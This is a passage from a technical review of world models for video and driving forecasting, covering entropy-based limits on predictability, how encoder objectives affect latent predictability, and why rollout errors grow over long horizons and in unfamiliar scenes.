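*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) found that the same V-JEPA 2 model did not predict a hidden object's motion beyond the first step. After further training with the same method of hiding parts of the video, the model predicted the motion for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The motion was therefore predictable, but the original model had not learned to predict it.

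The negative results for DINO-WM and LeWM are weak evidence about their quality. Both predictors need actions from a simulated pushing task, and household video contains none, so Maheshwari supplied zeros. This puts the predictors off-distribution but doesn't affect the controls. The result for V-JEPA 2.1 comes from a single checkpoint (one saved version of the model). V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 also differ in several ways, including resolution and size, so we can't tell from this test which change made the predictor useful.

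Choosing among eleven clips is also easier than generating the future, and Maheshwari makes no claim about planning or control. But the result justifies his recommendation to report a persistence score beside every forecast score. This takes one extra pass through the model and no further training.

V-JEPA 2.1 still gets 26.4% of the questions wrong. Its wrong answers are split evenly between earlier and later clips, and only 18% of them are next to the correct clip, about as many as random guessing would give. A better model might be able to answer these questions, or the opening clip might not contain enough information to answer them, as when someone at a counter could equally well pick up a knife or turn on the tap. Maheshwari proposes giving people the same test to find out, and calls the result the most important quantity that the study leaves unmeasured.

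### What the past leaves open

Researchers distinguish reducible uncertainty (often called "epistemic"), which more data or a better model could remove, from irreducible uncertainty (often called "aleatoric"), which remains even for the best possible forecaster. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a construction site with a layout unlike any in the training data for reducible uncertainty. Irreducible uncertainty about people comes from where they intend to go and exactly how they will move on the way there.

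The log score splits exactly into these two parts. If $p$ is the true probability of each outcome and $q$ the forecast, then

$$-\sum p\ln q \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum p\ln p}_{\text{irreducible}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum p\ln\frac{p}{q}}_{\text{reducible}}$$

A forecast of 0.5 at the van has a loss of 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.325 is the entropy of the outcome, which is irreducible, and 0.368 comes from the bad forecast. For a sequence such as a video, the irreducible part is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about each new step given all the previous steps.

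The irreducible part depends on what the forecaster has observed. *Predictive Information* measures what the observations contribute, as the average amount that the past reveals about the future:

$$I_{\text{pred}} = \left\langle \ln\frac{P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})}{P(\text{future})} \right\rangle$$

In the lane example, if the pushes follow a bell curve, the past gives 0.83 nats of information about the position one step ahead but only 0.065 nats about the position ten steps ahead. The skill of the best forecast rises from 0.05 at one step to 0.33 at ten. Skill measures the advantage over copying, so it can rise even as almost all of the past's information about the future is lost.

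*Complexity Through Nonextensivity* shows that the information in a recording that helps predict what comes next grows more slowly than the total information, so the predictive share tends towards zero as the recording gets longer. This supports forecasting selected features of a scene instead of every pixel.

Randomness is not the only source of limits. In a chaotic system, exact laws fix the future, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the initial measurement error is $\delta_0$, errors grow at rate $\lambda$, and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for

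$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors double every second and an error of one metre makes the forecast useless, measuring the starting position to the nearest centimetre gives 6.6 seconds of useful forecast, and measuring it to the nearest millimetre gives 10 seconds. Every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same 3.3 seconds, so better sensors bring diminishing returns. This limit applies even to a perfect model and is separate from the errors a model adds during rollout.

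### Estimating the ceiling for traffic and video

The calculations above rely on known probabilities, which nobody has for a real street, and a model's prediction error is a poor substitute. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), changing the colours in simulated videos altered the prediction error although the physical events stayed the same. A high error may therefore reflect a scene's appearance rather than its unpredictability.

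For sequences of places or speeds, researchers estimate the entropy $S$ from the data and convert it into a maximum accuracy $\Pi$. The conversion uses Fano's inequality, with $C$ possible outcomes:

$$S = -\Pi\log_2\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(C-1)$$

The van scene has two outcomes and an entropy of 0.469 bits, so $\Pi = 0.9$, which is the accuracy of always answering "nobody". *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes the best-known application, which puts the ceiling for predicting human mobility as high as 93%.

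Such a percentage depends on how finely the researchers divide the world. *Predictability of road traffic and congestion in urban areas* (2014) applies the method to the speeds of more than 20,000 taxis in Beijing, sorted into bands of, for example, 10 km/h. With a single band from 0 to 100 km/h, every forecast would be correct but useless. With finer divisions, the entropy rises, and *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) notes that the entropy of a path tends to infinity as positions become more precise. We therefore can't use a ceiling of 93% for predicting which district someone will visit to infer how well a model could predict whether that person will step off the kerb.

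More recent work estimates the Bayes error rate, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. *BER-PEF* (2026) does this for human mobility, partly to avoid weaknesses in the entropy estimates. The estimate still holds only for one dataset, task and way of representing the data.

*OpenTraj* (2020) uses recorded pedestrian paths directly to estimate how widely paths vary after similar beginnings, giving more weight to the closest matches. An engineer could do the same for the van by counting. After 1,000 comparable approaches, with a pedestrian on about 100 of them, the engineer would know the true rate to within about two percentage points. But it is hard to decide which approaches are comparable. If the engineer counts school streets and quiet streets together, a difference that a good model could use will look like chance.

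Other researchers derive the split from the models' own probabilities. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) does this for driving paths and finds that both kinds of uncertainty are useful indicators of error. However, the resulting estimate of how much any model could predict is limited by what these models miss. If none of them uses brake lights, they may all treat a predictable stop as random.

For video, the most ambitious attempts use scaling laws. Researchers train models of increasing size, plot the loss (the error that training minimizes), and fit a curve that levels off at a constant. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpreted this constant as the entropy of the data. They trained on about 100 hours of web video, with each clip reduced to 16 small frames, encoded as 4,096 numerical codes. The fit against model size levelled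 off at 1.01 nats per code, and the fit against computing power at 0.95.

Those two estimates differ by about 246 nats over a whole clip, though they look close. The uncertainty about the pedestrian behind the van is 0.325 nats, about 750 times smaller. A model could therefore be very near the estimated ceiling and still have learned nothing about pedestrians. Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that accuracy at recognizing objects in images kept improving even as the loss approached its apparent limit.

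The constant also depends on the encoding. For the same set of images, it was 1,047 nats per image with 256 codes and 3,246 with 1,024. It equals the entropy only if an unlimited model with unlimited data would reproduce the data perfectly, which Henighan and colleagues explicitly assume.

Driving models follow similar curves. *GAIA-1* (2023) used a power law plus a constant to forecast its final loss from models trained with less than a twentieth of the computing power. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate curve to the loss of each of eleven sizes of video model during training. The curve for the smallest model levelled off at 0.147 and the curve for the largest at 0.078. The streets were the same for every model, so these constants reflect the limits of each network, not of the traffic. Even a perfect model's loss would not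 reach zero, because training adds random noise to each clip and no model can fully identify the added noise. The curves were still useful for planning, since the loss of a much larger model came within 3.6% of the value forecast before training.

Latent world models have the same difficulty. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fitted an irreducible term to the forecasts of robot models with up to 8 billion parameters. That term measures error in the latents of one fixed encoder, so it excludes anything the encoder leaves out.

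Waymo has come closest to measuring a limit on how well any model could predict traffic. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models forecast the paths of up to eight road users for 11 seconds and assign probabilities to those paths, so the log score applies. The scaling curve fitted much better with a constant term than without one, which might mean that the models were nearing the entropy of traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues leave that question open and list other possible explanations, including too little data, repeated and overlapping examples, and details lost between the car's perception system and the model.

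The best log score on new data is still an upper limit on how unpredictable traffic is, given the same inputs, because no forecaster can score lower than the irreducible part on average. The fitted constant may not be an upper limit, because it describes models that nobody has trained.

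## Which design choices make a model's internal states easier to predict?

Developers can make a model's latents easier to predict by changing the encoder, even though traffic itself stays just as unpredictable. The encoder produces both the latent that the predictor starts from and the latent it has to forecast, so the error can fall either because the predictor has improved or because the target has become easier. An easier target is an improvement if the encoder has left out only irrelevant details, such as reflections in a van's windows, but it makes the model worse if the encoder has left out a pedestrian.

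Scardecchia and Yang measure latent predictability as the squared error of a one-step forecast, divided by the variance of the latents:

$$U = \frac{\sum \lVert z_{t+1} - \hat{z}_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z_{t+1} - \bar{z}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average latent. A score of 0 means a perfect forecast, and a score of 1 means the forecast is no better than always predicting the average. The division matters because latents have no natural unit. An encoder that multiplies every latent by 0.01 cuts the raw squared error by a factor of 10,000 without improving any forecast, but leaves $U$ unchanged.

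Copying the current latent as the prediction for the next one can still produce a good score. If successive latents have a correlation of $\rho$, this persistence baseline scores $U = 2(1-\rho)$, or 0.04 when $\rho = 0.98$. A low $U$ may therefore mean that the predictor is good or that the latents hardly change from one frame to the next.

### Latents trained only to be predictable

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe what happens when developers train an encoder and a predictor together with no goal except a low prediction error. The easiest solution is the constant latent of Zhu's example, a failure that researchers call representation collapse. LeWorldModel, the "LeWM" of Maheshwari's multiple-choice test, avoids it with a second term in the loss:

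$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The second term, a regularizer, projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a standard bell curve. Constant latents fail this test in every direction. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the test counts.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, report a control run without the regularizer. The raw error of forecasts five steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002. The planner's success rate fell on all four simulated tasks:

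| Task | With regularizer | Without regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| PushT: push a T-shaped block into position | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom: reach a point in the next room | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher: move a two-jointed arm to a target | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube: place a cube with a robot arm | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, but the Reacher figure with the regularizer comes from a later, larger evaluation, so Min and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. The sizes of the drops are approximate, but there was a drop on every task. Choosing between the two versions by raw latent error would have meant picking the one that almost never moved the block into position.

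The regularizer can also hurt performance. On PushT, the success rate stayed above 80% for weights between 0.01 and 0.2, but dropped sharply at 0.5, where the regularizer outweighed the prediction loss. On TwoRoom, the simplest task, LeWorldModel did worse than two rival models. Maes and colleagues suggest that the scene varies in too few ways for the latents to follow a bell curve in 192 dimensions. However, their probes recovered the moving dot's position from LeWorldModel's latents at least as accurately as from the rivals' latents, so the weakness may lie in the predictor or the planner.

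### Slow features

A model can pass the bell-curve test even if its latents omit part of the scene. The regularizer compares latents from different clips at the same time step, but doesn't constrain how they change within a clip. Suppose an encoder records only which street the car is on. Its latents differ between clips, as the regularizer requires, but stay constant within each clip, so the next latent is perfectly predictable even though the van and the pedestrian are missing.

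Slow features are quantities that change little over time. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to show what the latents contained at different stages of training. Early in training, the decoded pictures showed only slow features, and more of the scene appeared later. Scardecchia and Yang cite work on another model whose latents lost the arrangement of foreground objects when the background was static.

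Dividing by the variance does not reveal this kind of partial collapse, because the latents still vary between clips. A tester has to use a decoder or probes to check what the latents contain.

### Latents trained only to reconstruct

A reconstruction loss prevents total collapse because a decoder can't reconstruct different frames from the same latent. But it doesn't train the encoder to make each latent easy to predict from the one before. It also rewards accurate reconstruction of every pixel, predictable or not, so the flicker of leaves behind a van may take up more of the latent than the van's position.

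Scardecchia and Yang use artificial data to show the problem. Each observation has 102 numbers. Two give the position of a point, which each action moves by a known amount. The other 100 are random noise, redrawn at every step. An ideal encoder for forecasting would keep only the two position numbers, while one for reconstruction would keep all 102.

They trained encoders for reconstruction, for predictability, or for both. They then froze each encoder and trained three small networks on its latents, to forecast the next latent, read the signal and reconstruct the observation. With latents of 100 numbers, the results were:

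- With reconstruction alone, the next latent was as hard to predict as the raw observation. The signal was recoverable only when the latent was almost as large as the observation, because the noise varied as much as the signal and reconstruction had no reason to favour either.
- With predictability alone, the errors for the signal and the next latent were about a hundred times lower, but most of the observation was lost.
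- With both, the reconstruction was nearly as good as with reconstruction alone, and the error for the next latent was almost 50 times lower.

The third result is possible only if noise took up a small share of the latents' variance, since the latents still contained fresh noise, which nobody can forecast. For example, if a latent holds one signal number and one noise number of equal variance, half of its variance is unpredictable. If the encoder multiplies the signal by ten, the unpredictable share falls to 1 part in 101. The latent loses no information, because a decoder can divide by ten again. Rescaling does not make the noise more predictable, but it can help training because more of the predictor's loss then comes from the signal, which the predictor can learn.

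### Four ways to add predictability

For real video, Scardecchia and Yang combine the two goals in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a temporal objective, which relates the latents of two nearby frames. A weight $\lambda$ of 0 gives ordinary reconstruction training. They compare four temporal objectives:

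- **Latent prediction:** forecast the next latent from the present latent and the action.
- **Pixel prediction:** forecast the next frame from the same inputs.
- **Contrastive prediction:** pick out the true next frame from frames of other videos.
- **Inverse dynamics:** work out which action the robot took from the latents before and after it.

Each objective needs a small auxiliary network, which is discarded after the autoencoder is trained. The encoder is then frozen, and the world model is trained on its latents. All the autoencoders started from the same published image model, and the data were about 53,000 videos of a robot arm handling objects.

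In the first comparison, all the autoencoders were trained to the same reconstruction error, so any difference between the world models would come from how the latents were arranged and not from how much detail they kept. Latent prediction lowered the world model's pixel error by 3.0% on familiar scenes and 14.0% off-distribution. Pixel prediction barely helped, perhaps because it rewards a better forecast of the picture but doesn't directly constrain the latents.

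Latent prediction needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach the same reconstruction error, and contrastive prediction about 22 times as many. Those encoders therefore had much more training on robot video, which might account for some of the gain. A later comparison controls for this by using equal numbers of updates.

### A decoder that sees an earlier frame

The slow training suggests that the two goals conflict. When $\lambda$ was raised from 0 to 0.7 with an ordinary decoder, the share of latent variance that a linear predictor could not forecast fell from 0.21 to 0.07, but the reconstruction error rose by 54%.

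Scardecchia and Yang reduce the conflict by giving the decoder a past frame as well as the latent. Successive frames share most of their content, so the latent has to supply only what changed. In the van scene, the decoder could copy the kerb and the parked van from the earlier frame, but the latent would have to encode a pedestrian who had since appeared. Adding the past frame cut the reconstruction error by 17 to 25% at every weight. At a weight of 0.5, the error matched that of an ordinary autoencoder trained only to reconstruct, and the unpredictable share was about half the autoencoder's.

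The latents are then informative only when combined with the earlier frame. When Scardecchia and Yang blocked the decoder from seeing that frame, the reconstruction error rose by about three quarters for a model with no temporal objective and fivefold for one whose temporal objective had a weight of 0.7. Relying on the starting frame for a whole rollout suits a robot at a table better than a moving car, whose surroundings soon look little like that frame. Scardecchia and Yang list navigation and first-person video among the areas that still need testing.

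### Results on robot video

In the main comparison, every autoencoder received 80,000 updates and every world model 100,000. The pixel errors in the table are multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns give the correlation between robots' success rates inside the world model and in real trials. Lower is better in every column except those two.

| Training of the autoencoder | Next-latent error | Pixel error, familiar | Pixel error, off-distribution | FVD | Agreement, 10 steps | Agreement, 2 steps |
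|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 0.232 | 14.34 | 36.15 | 39.1 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, past-frame decoder | 0.212 | 14.00 | 31.45 | 36.0 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Inverse dynamics, past-frame decoder | 0.155 | 13.07 | 27.92 | 33.2 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, past-frame decoder | 0.046 | 14.28 | 27.54 | 45.6 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Inverse dynamics lowered the off-distribution pixel error by 23%, and latent prediction lowered it by 24%. The past-frame decoder lowered it by 13% without any temporal objective, so it accounts for more than half of each reduction. The off-distribution videos came from separate robot set-ups that reproduce four tasks from the training collection, so they test a new setting more than a new kind of event.

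On familiar scenes, latent prediction gave the most predictable latents, with less than a third of the next-latent error of inverse dynamics, but it had a higher pixel error and the worst FVD of the four. A smaller weight on latent prediction removed the FVD penalty. With a different encoder, DINOv2, a weight of 0.1 cut the next-latent error from 0.522 to 0.156 and improved every video score. A weight of 0.7 cut the error further, to 0.026, but more than doubled the FVD, so a developer who tuned the weight by latent error alone would choose the worse video model.

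Latent prediction may also have made the latents change more slowly. It placed frames from the same video closer together, relative to frames from different videos, than reconstruction did. Inverse dynamics had the opposite effect and still lowered the next-latent error by a third, so slower latents probably don't explain its gain. The persistence control that Maheshwari recommends would show how much of the fall to 0.046 could be achieved by copying the current latent. The world models did use the actions, though. When Scardecchia and Yang substituted the actions from another clip, the pixel error on familiar scenes rose by 62 to 77% for the models with a past-frame decoder.

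For the last two columns, three robot controllers attempted 17 tasks inside each world model, and a vision-language model judged whether each attempt succeeded. In a check on 48 real recordings, the judge agreed with the human labels on 42. On the other six, it counted a failure as a success, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

The world model is a diffusion model, which generates a latent by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Using fewer steps takes less compute. At ten steps, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.57 or 0.62, but the standard errors are between 0.07 and 0.10 and the ranges overlap. The original autoencoder, with no further training, also reached 0.57. At two steps, agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.51 and 0.67, gains far too large to be due to the choice of tasks. The models trained only to reconstruct ranked two of the controllers in the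 wrong order at two steps, while the models with a temporal objective ranked all three correctly. More predictable latents therefore clearly helped at two steps and may have helped at full quality, with ten.

### Dimension, smoothness and straightness

Scardecchia and Yang also measured how the temporal objectives changed the dimension of the latent space, meaning the number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variance. The dimension fell from 345 for ordinary reconstruction to 239 with inverse dynamics and 110 with latent prediction. Fewer directions leave the predictor less to learn, but the drop is also a mild form of collapse. Latents can also be too small. Maes and colleagues found that success on PushT dropped when the latent had fewer than about 184 numbers and hardly improved above that size.

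A latent is smoother when it varies less between neighbouring parts of the image. Fine-scale variation made up 6.7% of the spectrum with ordinary reconstruction, 4.9% with latent prediction and 4.3% with inverse dynamics. In the earlier comparison at equal reconstruction quality, contrastive prediction gave smoother latents than latent prediction but smaller gains in most tests, so smoothness alone does not explain the better forecasts.

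Straightness concerns time. If $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is the step from one latent to the next, it is the average cosine of the angle between successive steps:

$$S = \text{mean}\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the path is straight, so a predictor can get the direction of the next step by continuing the last one. Straight paths may also help a planner that compares latents by distance. Such a planner needs the distance a robot would have to travel, which can be long even when two points are close together in a picture, as when the robot has to go round a wall by the door. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalized bends in the path and found that straight-line distance between latents became a better guide to the distance along the route. Their planner also succeeded significantly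 more often.

LeWorldModel's paths became straighter during training on PushT without an explicit straightening penalty. Maes and colleagues suspect that this happens because the regularizer doesn't constrain changes over time, which also allows slow features. They call the straightening a form of temporal collapse, though one that appears to help planning. Adding a penalty can straighten the paths further, and *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports clearer gains from it on Cube and TwoRoom. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) varied the strength of the penalty, with three training runs per setting. Results were best with strong penalties on Cube and TwoRoom, and with a weight of only 0.005 on Reacher.

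No single penalty strength therefore suits every task. The penalty could also do harm when the important event is abrupt. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the path of any latent state that encodes pedestrians will bend, and the encoder can reduce that bend by giving the pedestrian less weight.

### Single forecasts, sampled forecasts and repeated runs

LeWorldModel's predictor is deterministic and minimizes squared error. In the van example, it would therefore forecast an average of the latents with and without a pedestrian, much like the grey pixel.

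The diffusion models of Scardecchia and Yang instead sample one possible future at a time. Different starting noise gives different rollouts, but an engineer can reproduce a rollout exactly by storing its noise. Squared error penalizes sampled forecasts, as it did on the one-pixel street, so a deterministic predictor's lower next-latent error does not by itself show that it has learned more.

Both designs also vary between training runs, because a different random seed produces a different model. For LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues report an average success rate of 96% on PushT over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Each seed was tested on the same 50 cases, so its lead over DINO-WM, which scored 92%, amounts to two cases. Adding a reconstruction loss lowered the average to 86% and raised the standard deviation to 7.5 points. LeWorldModel plans with latents alone and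 never has to produce a picture for a judge, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those on robot video.

Other choices mattered as much. Randomly switching off 10% of the predictor's units during training raised success from 78% to 96%, and using a larger predictor than the standard one lowered it to 87%.

In the robot-video experiments, the next-latent errors of 0.046 and 0.155 had standard errors of 0.001 over three seeds, compared with 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The improvement in latent predictability is therefore much larger than the variation between runs. The agreement with real robot trials is less certain because it comes from one training seed, and its standard errors reflect only the choice of tasks. Training the same seed for longer gave a similar pattern, but that is not an independent repetition.

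Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect being studied. Min and colleagues fine-tuned LeWorldModel from three different starting points with the same objective, data and number of updates. On Reacher, the resulting models succeeded in 150, 159 and 168 of the same 256 episodes, a range of seven percentage points. The average difference between the training objectives they were comparing was at most 2.9 points on any of the four tasks.

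## Why do forecasts worsen over longer horizons and in unfamiliar scenes?

Errors accumulate in a rollout because the predictor takes its own earlier predictions as input. In an unfamiliar scene, each new error is larger, and a long rollout can drift into unfamiliar states even when it started from a familiar one.

### How errors add up

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, derive the growth of error for a linear predictor, which multiplies the present latent by a fixed matrix $A$ and the action by a fixed matrix $B$. The real latents then follow

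$$z_{k+1} = A z_k + B a_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where the residual $\varepsilon_k$ is the predictor's error over one step when it starts from the real latent. A rollout doesn't have the real latents, so it computes $\hat{z}_{k+1} = A\hat{z}_k + B a_k$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the actions, which are the same in both, and leaves a rule for the error $e_k = z_k - \hat{z}_k$:

$$e_{k+1} = A e_k + \varepsilon_k$$

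The rollout starts from a real latent, so $e_0 = 0$. After $H$ steps the error is

$$e_H = \varepsilon_{H-1} + A\varepsilon_{H-2} + \dots + A^{H-1}\varepsilon_0$$

If no residual is larger than $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the error stays within a limit set by the amplification factor $G_H$:

$$\lVert e_H\rVert \leq G_H\,\varepsilon_{\max}, \qquad G_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert A^i\rVert$$

The norm $\lVert A^i\rVert$ is the most that $i$ steps can stretch any error. Compare two systems with two state variables each:

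$$A_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{coupled}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 1\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Over five steps, the coupled system can accumulate two and a half times as much error as the uncoupled one, even though both matrices have 0.9 as their only eigenvalue. The eigenvalue alone would suggest that errors shrink by a tenth at each step in both systems.

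| | $i=0$ | $i=1$ | $i=2$ | $i=3$ | $i=4$ | $G_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| Coupled | 1.00 | 1.53 | 2.11 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 10.3 |

The two variables are like a car's position and speed. In the separate system, an error in either one fades without affecting the other. In the coupled system, every step adds the speed error to the position error, as it would for a real car. A speed error of 1 produces position errors of 1, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.9 over the next four steps, even as the speed error itself shrinks to 0.66. The eigenvalues describe only the eventual decay. As the horizon grows without limit, the factor approaches 10 for the separate system and exceeds 100 for the coupled one.

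$G_H$ describes the worst case. Actual errors are smaller because residuals in different directions partly cancel. Most real predictors are also nonlinear, so the matrix that describes them changes from state to state. In a chaotic scene, this matrix amplifies errors even if the model is perfect.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found nearly the same recursion in generated video. They adapted six pretrained video generators to show how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling it hangs from. Each generator produced 12 seconds of video in two-second windows, starting each window after the first from the two seconds it had just generated. A swinging lamp loses only 2 to 4% of its motion in two seconds, so old errors hardly fade. The average error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, because each window lagged slightly behind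 the real motion and almost all of that lag carried over into the next. Independent errors would have grown only with the square root of the number of windows.

### Training on real histories

Developers usually train a predictor on latents of real frames, a method called teacher forcing. In a rollout, the predictor receives its own imperfect output, a kind of input it was not trained on. *Orbis* (Mousakhan, Mittal et al., 2025) describes the result in driving models. During a turn, the model has to generate scenery that was not in view at the start, and its frames begin to blur. The blurred frames become the input for the next ones, and the car in the video comes to a halt. In Vista, one such model, the car stopped within ten seconds.

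To measure the effect of the mismatch, Li and colleagues gave each window a true history in place of the generated one. This removed 61 to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. When they delayed the true history by two frames, a twelfth of a second, five of the six generators did worse than with their own output. Replacing a generator's frames with clean renderings of the same motion made almost no difference. For the lamp, the errors therefore came from a wrong position and speed in the history rather than from degraded images, so a rollout can look sharp even when the position and speed it carries forward are wrong.

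A model can be trained on its own rollouts so that it learns to make smaller errors when its input is slightly wrong. You et al. compared this with one-step training on the simulated PushT and TwoRoom tasks, with three training runs per method. The one-step error ended at about 0.01 under both methods. Rollout training only slightly reduced the predictor's estimated sensitivity to disturbances that push its input away from the training data, from 10.7 to 9.8 on TwoRoom and from 11.4 to 10.6 on PushT. A rollout that begins in a recorded clip and follows the recorded actions mostly stays near the recording, so it teaches the model little about other actions.

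### States outside the data

Developers normally report the average error on clips held back from the training collection. That average weights each kind of scene by its share of the clips. If scenes with pedestrians make up 1% of the clips but 20% of a school route, the mean squared error on the route could be up to 20 times the reported one. A flooded street that appears in no clip has no weight, so two models could make identical forecasts for every recorded street and completely different ones for the flooded street, yet have the same reported error. You et al. prove more generally that an average error of zero on the data puts no limit on the error elsewhere.

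Any limit on the error in unfamiliar states therefore needs an extra assumption. You and colleagues assume that the residual grows at most in proportion to the distance $r$ from the data:

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \leq \delta_0 + L\,r$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the largest residual on familiar states, and $L$ is the rate at which the residual grows with distance from the data. Suppose $\delta_0 = 0.01$, $L = 0.5$ and the rollout stays within 0.1 of the data. The largest residual is then 0.06, and the limit on the coupled system's five-step error rises from 0.10 to 0.62.

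Training does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because a network's output can change abruptly just outside the data. The distance also depends on the encoder. An encoder that ignores water would place the flooded street at a distance of zero from the familiar ones. Measuring $L$ directly would require the true outcomes of actions that nobody took, which only a simulator can supply, so You and colleagues measured the sensitivity instead.

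A long forecast can lead a model into unfamiliar states, where its errors grow. In a test on orbital motion, *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reports a speed error that rose from 4.6% after 25 steps to 36% after 200, because the path had left the range of states seen in training. The effect depends on the system. For circulation in a cavity, the error was only 1.9% after 1,000 steps.

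### Physical laws outside the training range

Nobody can say exactly which situations a model trained on web video has seen. Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) by training video generators from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional simulator. In the simplest task, a ball rolls at constant speed. The model receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main models had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters.

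For speeds and ball sizes inside the training range, the 310-million-parameter model with the most data had a speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on the simulator's own videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 when its training set grew tenfold, then rose to 0.358 when the set grew tenfold again.

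The model handled new values better when familiar ones surrounded them. If the training set lacked a wide band of middle speeds, the model shifted the ball's speed towards one in its training data, but it was mostly correct when the missing band was narrow. In collisions between two balls, the error was also small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for combinations outside them.

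Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a law. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse. After training on red balls and blue squares, another model turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests.

Failures on unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects were easier to fix. In a task with falling and colliding objects, the share of physically implausible videos for new combinations fell from 67% to 10% when the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60. SSIM, a standard image score, rose only from 0.943 to 0.951 over the same increase, although people could easily see the improvement. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations still produced implausible videos in 24% of cases.

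Li and colleagues report more encouraging results for generators trained on videos of swinging lamps. The lamps' effective lengths, which determine how fast they swing, ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training. In every test, three of the six generators produced swings with the timing of a lamp shorter than any in training when the true length was 0.70 metres, and longer than any in training when it was 1.76 metres. The best generator, Wan, had a median error in length of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away.

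For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same videos without a pretrained generator. These made about half as much error as Wan on validation cases, but they extended the timing beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. They also merged three lamps into one when three hung in the picture. Choosing a model by its error on familiar videos would therefore have favored one that did worse on these tests.

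Pretraining probably explains much of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues, who deliberately did not use it. It also makes Li and colleagues' result harder to interpret, because the lengths were absent from the lamp videos but swinging objects may well have appeared in the pretraining data. Pretraining was not enough by itself, since none of the generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests before being adapted.

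Brief events remained difficult. A version of Wan that also learned to simulate a block rocking on a shaking floor reproduced less than a third of the sudden loss of speed when the block hits the floor. Giving it the true history lowered the overall error, but it still reproduced less than half of the loss of speed. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning in video, finds a related weakness when the result of one physical law becomes the starting point for another. It also finds that video models do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

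Building structure into a model can help it handle unfamiliar scenes. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* tested a fluid model with built-in physical structure at 1.5 times the gravity in its training data, and its error stayed as small as it was at the training gravity. A control model without that structure fitted the training gravity well but failed at the new one. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) argues from examples of edited scenes that a simulator working in three dimensions generalizes better than a fine-tuned Cosmos video model. Example videos are weaker evidence than measured errors, however.

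### Long rollouts in driving

Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026), in *Orbis 2*, divide 16 seconds of generated driving into four windows, compute the FVD of each, and report how fast it rises:

$$\text{FVD-slope} = \frac{\text{FVD}_4 - \text{FVD}_1}{3}$$

The table gives their results on turns from nuPlan, a collection of driving recordings, and on Waymo's recordings. Lower is better throughout.

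| Model | FVD over 6 s, nuPlan turns | FVD over 6 s, Waymo | FVD-slope, nuPlan turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 353.3 | 351.4 | 434.7 |
| GEM | 318.7 | 218.6 | 258.0 |
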